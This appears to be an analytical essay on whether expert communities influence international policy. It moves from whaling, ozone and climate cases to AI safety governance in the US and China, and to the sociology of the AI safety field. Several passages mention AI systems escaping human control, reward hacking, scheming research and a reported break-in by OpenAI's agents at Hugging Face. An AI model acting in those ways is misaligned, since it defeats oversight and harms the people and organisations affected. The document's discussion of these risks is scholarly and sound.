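A later history, *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), credits better scientific advice more for the turn towards conservation, but agrees that the argument afterwards became a dispute over values in which science had little place. In 1993 the chair of the commission's Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission had set aside the committee's unanimous advice on how to calculate safe catches.

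Two points complicate an explanation of this case based only on interests. First, the cetologists had little to offer initially. The fisheries scientist John Gulland recalled that in 1955 almost nobody was making quantitative studies of whale stocks. The scientists' figures improved as the industry declined, so it is hard to say which change got their advice heard. Second, Peterson thinks the cetologists limited the choices even when they were out of favour, helping to prevent the most permissive policies in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective ones later. This influence is easy to miss because the evidence for it consists of failed proposals.

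### Allies and rival experts

In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) treats experts as one party to a negotiation. He calls an epistemic community a natural coalition of "believers" whose main interest is to grow large enough to get its policy adopted. It does this partly by changing what the other parties think they would gain or lose from an agreement.

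Suppose two countries share a river that would cost $60 million to clean. The upstream country would pay at most $40 million and the downstream country at most $10 million, so they have no deal. Scientists then show that the pollution also reaches the upstream country's drinking water, and it becomes willing to pay up to $55 million. Together the two would now pay up to $65 million, so a deal is possible. But the science doesn't determine whether the upstream country should pay $50 million, $55 million or something in between. That depends on which country bargains better or can more easily walk away.

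Sebenius complains that Haas's approach has almost no theory of this bargaining, even though experts ultimately exert their influence through it. He argues that knowledge and power are bound together in a negotiation and that treating them as competing explanations is a mistake. This is a more moderate claim than the one sceptics sometimes attribute to him, that experts count for nothing without powerful allies. Dunlop adds that experts may need allies who are better at politics, and that nobody has properly studied how such alliances affect the experts' own beliefs.

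Governments can also choose between groups of experts. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's study of health policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" disputed the accepted science of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. President Thabo Mbeki listened to these dissenters, and his government delayed treatment with antiretroviral drugs. Dunlop also studied hormones that promote growth or increase milk yields in cattle. Experts in Europe and America interpreted the same evidence differently, and the authorities on each side used their own experts to justify opposite policies.

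Divided experts make it easy for a government to follow its interests. These cases don't show what happens when the experts are united.

### Climate change

Climate scientists agree about as much as experts on a political subject ever do. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summaries governments approve line by line, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. Scientists had put the subject on the international agenda decades earlier, and their findings shaped the text of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Yet the world emitted over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1990, when the panel published its first report.

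The difference between ozone and climate policy counts against the view that knowledge drives policy. It is most likely due to cost. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so cutting them affects nearly every industry and voter. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice under the same president, although the scientific evidence did not weaken between the two withdrawals. Solar power has spread quickly largely because it became cheap.

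A defender of Haas could answer that climate scientists agree about what causes warming but much less about what to do. They have no single policy enterprise, and some of them favour carbon taxes or nuclear power while others do not. By Haas's definition they may not be an epistemic community, in which case his theory never predicted that they would succeed. This is a fair answer, though it makes the theory apply to fewer cases. Defenders can also point out that emissions would probably be higher if nobody had understood the danger. The climate case shows that agreement among scientists is not enough to produce action on the scale they recommend, but not that they had no influence.

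### AI safety in the United States and China

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) examines why a transnational coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over AI policy in the United States and China. Kalish compares case studies of the two countries from 2015 to 2024.

Kalish blames the AI safety community's failure on competition between the great powers. He concludes that the community had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, so it did not fail for lack of expertise or organisation. In the United States, the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political divisions and pressure for deregulation followed, and the government returned to deploying AI for strategic advantage. The Chinese government supported principles of AI ethics and gave some experts a place in its institutions,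 but it prioritised ideological conformity and national security.

American and Chinese experts have both publicly worried about AI systems that escape human control, so disagreement between them probably doesn't explain what happened. Policy analysts have also used the rivalry between the two countries to argue against the safety researchers' priorities. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argued that the American focus on catastrophic risk in talks with China was counterproductive because it left China free to win over other countries with a more positive vision of AI (CNAS, 2025). The think tank's analysts were also experts advising a government, and their advice fitted the government's wish to stay ahead.

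The design of the thesis can't establish that rivalry was the cause. The United States and China are each other's main rival in AI, so the supposed cause and the result were the same in both countries. A researcher would need to add countries outside the contest to see whether safety experts did better there. The European Union, for example, passed a law in 2024 that imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, but it also has few such developers of its own to protect. The thesis's account of the United States also includes domestic causes. A Congress that rarely agrees on technology laws, and companies that dislike regulation, might have stopped the safety researchers even if China had no AI industry.

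The Chinese case may also be less bleak than Kalish's conclusion implies. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, concern about AI safety began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped make safety a legitimate subject for policy. Some of those with foreign connections later developed a national AI safety body. Carnegie adds that safety still came second to economic growth. The experts seem to have influenced China's agenda without displacing the government's main goal, which is roughly what one would expect under a moderate version of the interest view.

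### The United States after 2024

The thesis ends just before American policy changed much more sharply. In October 2023 President Joe Biden had ordered companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July the administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*.

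Knowledge about AI had hardly changed between the two presidencies, so the new president's different aims and allies explain the reversal much better than new knowledge does. The reversal also counts against the prediction that states keep their new positions after experts lose their access. But the administration kept some of the researchers' work. The renamed centre continued to test advanced models, focusing on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These tests were useful to a government worried about national security, which suggests that it dropped the advice that did not serve its interests and kept some that did.

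In mid-September 2026 Trump was still rejecting new restraints on AI (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *"Robust Internal Control"*, 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI.

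The accord could reflect expert advice, company interests or that summer's incidents, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The incidents probably explain the timing best. Researchers had recommended outside audits for years, but this administration had shown little interest in requiring them. It signed the accord within weeks of published reports on the break-in.

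Company interest is the best explanation for the accord's weak form. A voluntary promise commits the companies to little and may reduce the pressure for a law. But not all of them wanted to avoid a law. On 9 September OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules might also have suited it, particularly if they replaced a variety of state laws. The president's own dislike of regulation may therefore have mattered as much as the companies' lobbying. Even Biden's White House, which was more open to safety advice, had begun with voluntary promises. The one it obtained from seven companies in July 2023 included testing by outside experts.

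The experts' influence is easiest to see in the accord's content. Safety researchers developed the idea of external auditors, which may have reached the White House through the companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former AI safety researcher, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The accord's reported terms include something like the first proposal, the least burdensome for companies, but neither of the others. Interests seem to have shaped this choice more than expert persuasion did. This judgement is tentative because it rests on the dates and the reported terms, without drafts or testimony from the negotiators.

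### What power leaves open

Haas accepted in advance that power limits what experts can achieve, but he argued that governments keep wide latitude within those limits. They want to reduce uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth, so how they understand a problem still matters. A theory based on power may predict that two states will cooperate, but it usually predicts little about what they will agree to. Haas also regarded control over knowledge as a form of power, so in his view a government that depends on experts has given them some power.

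Bretton Woods supports this reply best, since American dominance was compatible with several different agreements. Whaling supports it less strongly. The reply is less reassuring if power decides the most important questions. For example, experts might write every technical detail of an AI audit while companies and governments decide that nobody has to act on the result.

The two views differ most clearly over advice that would require a powerful state to give something up. A good test would be a case in which American officials accept a limit that slows American companies, with no matching limit on China and no public anger to appease. If the officials' reasoning changed after contact with researchers, and before the companies or voters changed their minds, the case would strongly support Haas's account. So far the American record has no clear case of this kind.

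Comparing states with similar interests would also help. Several middle-sized countries use advanced AI but have no leading developer, and different researchers advise them. The experts would deserve credit for the content of these countries' rules if the rules differed in the way the advisers' views do, but not if the rules were much the same whoever gave the advice.

The most useful evidence of whose advice shaped the accord would be its drafts, compared with the companies' proposals and the researchers' earlier papers. The auditors' powers will also be informative. A company has good commercial reasons to welcome an auditor who reports privately to its board, but far fewer to welcome one who can publish a damaging finding or delay a product. Many safety researchers want something closer to the second kind.

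## The case that expert authority depends on framing and institutions

Haas and his realist critics disagree about what governments do with expert advice, but both mostly treat the advice as finished before it reaches negotiators. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists work and how societies use what they produce, doubt this. They think people settle which facts count, and who is an expert on them, together with the political question.

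Whoever chooses the question also chooses the evidence and the experts, even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the town with the fast road asks how many children cars have injured outside the school. Doctors and statisticians can answer from hospital records, and if the number is zero, the road looks safe. If the town instead asks whether children can walk to school alone, those records are of little use, because a road may have no injuries when parents are too frightened to let children near it. The town would then need to ask the parents, or a researcher who has interviewed them.

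### Litfin on the ozone negotiations

In *Ozone discourses*, Litfin (1994) re-examined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty in Haas's ozone case, and studied how the participants described the problem as well as who they were. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book from the India Environment Portal, she thought communities of experts gave only a partial picture because the negotiations depended on competition between bodies of knowledge. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* pairs her with Maarten Hajer, who studied acid rain, and credits critics of Haas's model with asking who holds power over knowledge.

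Litfin focuses on "knowledge brokers", who carry findings from scientists to policymakers. Haas counted several such officials as members of the community, so for him they mainly help the science reach policymakers. For Litfin, framing and interpretation are central, and a broker has to choose among several accurate ways of presenting a finding.

One such choice, which experts couldn't make from atmospheric chemistry alone, was the period over which to count the damage. Litfin credits a small group of experts, who had no conventional political or economic resources, with getting policymakers to think across generations. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so a count that ended at the next election would have included almost no damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that uncontrolled use could cause over 150 million extra skin cancers among Americans alive at the time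 or born by 2075. If the agency had stopped counting in 2000, the figure would have been a small fraction of that.

Ozone depletion could also have been framed as a matter of personal habits, for which governments would hardly need a treaty. In 1987 Donald Hodel, the US Secretary of the Interior, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves from ultraviolet light with hats and sunglasses. Newspapers ridiculed the idea and it went nowhere, although it didn't contradict any measurement of the ozone layer.

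Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators worked from models of slow, global loss. Haas says little about why an unexplained finding over an uninhabited continent should make anyone more willing to act. An approach based on framing can explain this. The models had failed to predict the hole, so its discovery made waiting for proof look reckless.

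The law also helped determine how much proof was enough. According to *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021), a petition drafted by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller compelled the American agency to plan for protecting the ozone layer long before the science was certain. Haas listed precaution among the values that members of the ozone community shared. But manufacturers had their own scientists, who advised waiting. Haas's list doesn't explain why one side's idea of sufficient proof prevailed, which is the question Litfin's approach addresses.

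The weakness of her approach is that every treaty has some frame behind it, so a historian who looks for the winning frame will always find one. Cheap substitutes for CFCs may have contributed more to the ozone agreement than framing did. A better test would be a case where the framing changed while the science stayed the same.

Scientists' central estimates of future warming barely changed between 1979 and 1988, and nobody presented new ones at the 1988 climate conference in Toronto. Scientists there stressed that the consequences were uncertain and possibly catastrophic, and the conference statement said they could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Climate change then rose quickly up the international agenda. These experts gained attention by emphasising uncertainty, whereas Haas expected experts to gain influence by reducing it. However, a severe drought in North America that summer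 probably helped as much as the statement did.

Frames can also spread from one problem to another. Grundmann's *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* cites 1990s research that found Americans understood the greenhouse effect mainly as part of the ozone problem, because the ozone hole was the closest model they had.

### Jasanoff and co-production

In *States of Knowledge*, an essay collection she edited, Jasanoff (2004) argues that scientific knowledge shapes institutions, identities and ways of speaking, and that they shape it in turn. She calls this "co-production" and treats it as a general feature of science and politics.

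Suppose a government worried about biological weapons founds an AI safety institute to test whether AI models could help someone make one. The institute hires biologists, who develop tests and publish results. Officials can now measure the danger, which gives them a reason to keep the institute and to treat its staff as the experts on AI risk. If the same government had worried about unfair hiring software, it would have hired different people, who would have produced different facts, though the two sets of facts could both be accurate.

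According to *The co-production of knowledge* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of Jasanoff's at Harvard, she regards both social context and the scientific method as part of scientific knowledge. This distinguishes her position from older theories, because she does not hold that social context overrides the method. Her position is easy to mistake for the claim that science is only politics, but it allows that a test may be sound even though politics explains why anyone ran it.

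In a later essay, *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, Jasanoff (2022) argues that experts who advise on policy, like politicians, have to respect different standpoints, combine conflicting opinions and find persuasive ways to cover the gap between what they know and what they would like to know. Each society has its own accepted ways of testing public knowledge, and people distrust experts who ignore them. If she is right, an AI research result that convinces officials in London may not convince officials in Beijing or Brasília, even if nobody disputes the experiment.

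### The epistemic culture of AI safety

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), applies these ideas to AI most fully. An epistemic culture is a group's practices for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The paper examines how AI safety researchers came to agree and how they recruit others who will, whereas Haas would ask whether they agree.

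It is a broad qualitative study of the community. In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team started in 2022 with projects supported by the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed that November. They also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Starting from one funder is a practical way to find members of a scattered community, but it tends to find the people that funder liked. It would be more likely to miss a university researcher who studied unreliable software on an ordinary public grant. In a separate project, which Princeton CITP lists alongside this one, the team studied how alignment researchers do their daily work.

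One account traces the community to the early 2000s and to overlapping groups: effective altruists, people who study existential risks (those that could end humanity or ruin its future), and longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who will live centuries from now. Members read many of the same books, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces concern about AI safety further back, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might escape the limits of their designers.

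Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru draw harsher conclusions from this ancestry, connecting the field to eugenics and to hopes of replacing humanity with something better. The history helps explain why these researchers worried about extinction before they worried about discrimination. But we can't use it to judge whether an advanced AI system could escape human control, because researchers can find a real problem even if their reasons for looking were odd.

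The study describes four practices that sustain the community: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can turn a shared moral concern into a claim to expertise.

Career advice confers expert authority by moving people into jobs that carry it. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and for years it told readers that almost nobody worked on existential risk from AI. It also lists openings at AI companies and in government. A student who began with a moral concern can become, a few years later, an AI company's safety researcher or a civil servant, and officials will consult that person because of the post. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum also confers status, and existing members control who gets it. A writer must earn their trust to join, and according to Transformer's *The perils of AI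 safety's insularity*, the forum's moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough.

A forecast such as "there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2040" sounds more like a finding than "I am afraid of what AI might do", and a politician can repeat it. At one of the forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023, he reportedly asked everyone in the room for their own probability of doom, which gave people used to producing such estimates an advantage over, for example, a labour lawyer. Forecasts do have the merit that they can be publicly proven wrong. Ahmed said in 2024 that she was curious what people who expected a decisive outcome within three to five years would say when the time was up, and the earliest of those dates is next year.

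Research papers turn the concern into technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is the standard example. It replaced a philosophical worry about superintelligence with five problems an engineer could work on, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer who makes progress on reward hacking can speak with some authority about the larger danger, even if the connection between the two is uncertain. Ahmed objects that the field defines safety so loosely that it is hard to measure whether its work has made systems safer.

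Prize competitions let a funder decide which question matters and what a good answer looks like. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) awarded $225,000 to six entries that might change the foundation's views on AI risk and when advanced AI would arrive. A winner could cite the prize as recognition of their expertise, although no university or journal had examined the essay. The foundation deserves credit for paying people to challenge its views, but it also chose the questions, so a sociologist who thought arrival dates were the wrong thing to ask about had little reason to enter.

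### What the study leaves open

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community is assured of continued input into the global debate on AI because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. This claim concerns the community's access to the debate and perhaps its influence on agendas. They did not trace any government decision through its drafts or compare this community with a similar one that failed, so their study can't show that the community caused any state to act differently.

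Ahmed went further in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), calling the community's influence on media and policy extraordinarily effective. There is better evidence of its influence on media than on policy. She estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field (UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*), and notes that philanthropists have paid for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms. On policy, Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, pointed to a bipartisan group of American senators whose plan included a section on guarding against AI risks but made headlines for its emphasis on innovation. Eight months later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The community's members had not left their posts, so having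 members in many institutions evidently does not protect a policy.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the community's way of calculating catastrophic harm has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which the companies wrote without consulting the public. These frameworks are a more promising place to look for influence, and a researcher could compare them line by line with earlier safety papers. This would show influence on companies' texts rather than states'.

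### The field's distance from universities

A government that can't judge a claim for itself will often ask whether other scientists have checked it. Critics say AI safety researchers have largely avoided such checks by building their field outside universities. Much of the work first appears on forums or as preprints, which are posted before peer review. The publication Transformer reports complaints that newcomers reinvent methods that language researchers already had. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds a good deal of AI safety work. Transformer also quotes a paper in which scientists compare studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language some fifty years ago, when researchers who badly wanted to find language read too much into what they saw. The scientists thought scheming was a serious enough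 risk to deserve more careful work.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length. The study is only a pilot, since the sample is small and he coded the papers alone. His test also seems too harsh. A new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own results, because nobody has had time to do one. He also did not apply the test to ordinary machine learning papers, which might fail it as well.

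Researchers in the field give several replies, one of which is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Slow review is a good reason to post a preprint first, but it doesn't justify skipping review, because authors can submit the same paper to a conference afterwards, as most machine learning researchers do. In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, described why safety researchers outside universities did not submit their work to conferences. The reasons included that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and that nobody wanted to write the papers.

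The history of neglect is a stronger defence. Krueger says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. In 2010, a researcher who wanted to study how to control very advanced AI could find few supervisors, reviewers or grants, and often had to work outside the universities or not work on it at all. As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as a nascent community without its own conference, though it held regular workshops at the large AI conferences.

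Defenders can also point out that leading academics later came to share the concern about AI risk. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have since warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. This shows that the question deserved attention earlier than universities gave it. It doesn't show that particular results are correct, since a given forum post about AI scheming can be wrong even if Bengio is right about the danger.

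The established checks are also open to question. Overworked reviewers in computer science have been using ChatGPT to review papers, and one major conference condemned the practice. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that AI research narrowed after the 1980s as it came to judge progress by benchmarks, shared tests that give each system a score. They think this brought great achievements but made it harder to deal with ethical harms and with systems that nobody can explain. When mainstream AI researchers resisted a safety researcher's work, they were therefore not necessarily judging it by a neutral standard.

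The critics have had trouble with reviewers too. The study by Ahmed and her colleagues appeared in Burrell and Metcalf's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The editors told Hendrix that they wanted to publish papers about power that other venues had rejected, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. In their introduction, Burrell and Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science will publish. They may be right, but having like-minded authors check each other's papers because outsiders don't appreciate them is close to what critics object to in AI safety.

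### Framing, venues and credentials

If this view is correct, influence over AI governance will go to whoever controls framing, venues and credentials, even while the evidence is unsettled. AI safety researchers could then gain or lose influence before anyone has shown whether their methods work.

The word "safety" shows how expert authority depends on framing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which included discrimination under safety, with a 2024 Californian bill that was mainly concerned with mass casualties and very large financial losses. The same model could pass one standard and fail the other, and an official applying the blueprint would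 need different advisers from one applying the bill. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, challenged the dominant frame by asking whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures does not face an existential danger. If the summit had adopted her frame, specialists in domestic abuse would have had as good a claim to attend as specialists in alignment.

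Control over credentials is also shifting. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. If officials increasingly decide who counts as a safety expert, this theory predicts that the field's priorities will move towards what officials care about, such as cyberattacks, even without a discovery that justifies the change. Ahmed says governments should turn to people who study AI's social effects at least as readily as to technical experts, and perhaps first. Her proposal is also a bid for authority, so the theory applies equally to it.

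Realists will answer that powerful states choose the frames, so framing adds nothing to an explanation based on interests. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. AI systems became more capable over this period, so weaker evidence of danger can't explain why "safety" disappeared from the title. But each host had economic reasons for its choice, so the change is equally consistent with the realist view and Jasanoff's.

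Comparing forums that the same states attend would better distinguish the two explanations. In Geneva, diplomats discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the laws of war, so the recognised experts are lawyers, officers and humanitarian organisations. The Bletchley summit was framed around the risk from the most advanced models. If researchers showed that AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, the finding would be treated in Geneva as evidence about whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, and at a summit like Bletchley as evidence about losing control of AI. If framing determines authority, safety researchers presenting this finding should carry much less weight in Geneva, even with the same governments present. If they were equally persuasive in both places, or if their influence simply followed what the strongest states wanted in each, framing would not explain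 their influence.

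## Whether AI safety researchers form one community

How far AI safety experts agree depends partly on who counts as one. If we count only people who study severe harm from advanced AI, the group shares the values that Haas's definition requires and a fairly detailed theory of what could go wrong. Its members also share the modest policy aim of making companies test their systems and disclose what they find, but they disagree on whether to slow or stop AI development. The requirement they meet least well is shared notions of validity, because they have no common standard for deciding when someone has established a claim.

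### Who belongs

If AI safety means any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, the field includes work on biased software, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that safety researchers often treat such work as marginal. They want the field to apply this broad definition in practice, so that people who study these harms join the same research programmes and conversations with officials. They may be right about which harms deserve attention, but people who share only a wish to reduce harm from AI, with no common view of its causes, belong with the interest groups and social movements in Haas's grid.

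A definition of the community can also be too narrow. If it includes only people who expect a catastrophe, their agreement that one is possible proves nothing, because the definition guarantees it. A fairer definition includes everyone who studies severe harm from advanced AI, whatever they conclude.

Researchers who study social harms, a field they usually call AI ethics, already work largely apart from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one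 ethics term would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. That share was 83.1 per cent.

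That figure should be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose safety authors make up a share p of a large field, ethics authors make up a share q, and everyone picks a co-author at random. The chance that a safety author picks an ethics author is p times q, and the reverse is equally likely, so mixed pairs make up 2pq of the total. Among authors in the study with at least two papers and a pure label, 55 per cent were in safety and 45 per cent in ethics, so random pairing would give about 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5 per cent, mixed pairs. The observed share was 16.9 per cent, roughly a third of that.

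The gap is real, but the method exaggerates it. The labels and the links come from the same papers, so writing a safety paper together both links two people and moves each of them towards the safety label. Any two topics in computer science would look somewhat separate on this measure, so it would help to have a comparison figure, such as one for research on images and research on language. The study also classed 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers as mixed. The published homophily figures fit together exactly as they would if every author belonged to one side or the other, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each to a side.

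They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent appeared in 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, these shares were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one is not very different. The distance between the fields is better evidence of a divide, since a chain of five steps or fewer joined about 17 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

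The study left out preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much safety research appears, so it may miss the safety researchers who are furthest from the ethics field. Researchers may also disagree with their co-authors or share beliefs with people they have never written with. The co-authorship network is a good reason to treat the two fields as closely related, but it doesn't show whether safety researchers agree among themselves.

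### Principled beliefs

In 2023, researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement shows a common value, but not a demanding one, since executives of competing companies could all sign it without changing their plans.

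Safety researchers want to prevent human extinction for different reasons. Longtermists want to protect the people who might live over the next million years, while others don't want themselves and their children to die. Suppose delaying advanced AI by twenty years would cut the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but people would go without AI-designed medicines in the meantime. A longtermist would gladly wait, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today might refuse, because many of them would die of diseases the medicines could have cured. The disagreement matters much less to researchers who think the danger is large and near, because both sets of values then favour caution.

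Ethics researchers often reject the priority that safety researchers give to extinction risk. In what Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", they argue that money, talent and attention spent on preventing an unlikely extinction are not available to help people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes an engineer could make to a model. These complaints are about what deserves attention first and what a useful remedy looks like, and neither disproves the other side's facts.

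Safety researchers as narrowly defined share the principled beliefs that Haas required, but the broader group shares no such beliefs beyond a general wish to prevent harm.

### Causal beliefs

In September 2026, 22 authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account of how automating AI research could go wrong. They include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as an economist, a philosopher and several policy analysts. Their theory starts from the fact that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. As these systems take over more of the research, they act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which act as still more researchers. If this loop runs fast enough, advances that would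 have taken years could take months or less. The authors call this an intelligence explosion.

The loop has to overcome several obstacles. One is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more work. A number called r compares the growth in automated research labour with the growing difficulty of the research. If r is below 1, progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. The cited estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

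The computing power needed to test new ideas might well also prevent an explosion. If tests need proportionally more of it as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether they do, but makes firmer claims about what an explosion would do. Society would have less time to adapt to dangers such as engineered viruses, people would find it harder to supervise AI systems, and whoever controlled the best systems might escape the usual checks on power.

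This is a causal theory in Haas's sense, and people from rival companies signed it. But researchers who disagreed had no reason to sign, and none of the 22 lists a Chinese affiliation, although some Chinese scientists have voiced similar fears. Interviews give some idea of how widely other researchers share the theory. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees largely agreed that AI systems would get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

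Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. The newest results come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run the same survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

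A quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything. That goes too far as a judgement on safety researchers, who are only a minority of the respondents. The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. It does show that a sceptical government could find many credentialed experts outside the safety field who share its doubts. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reports, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

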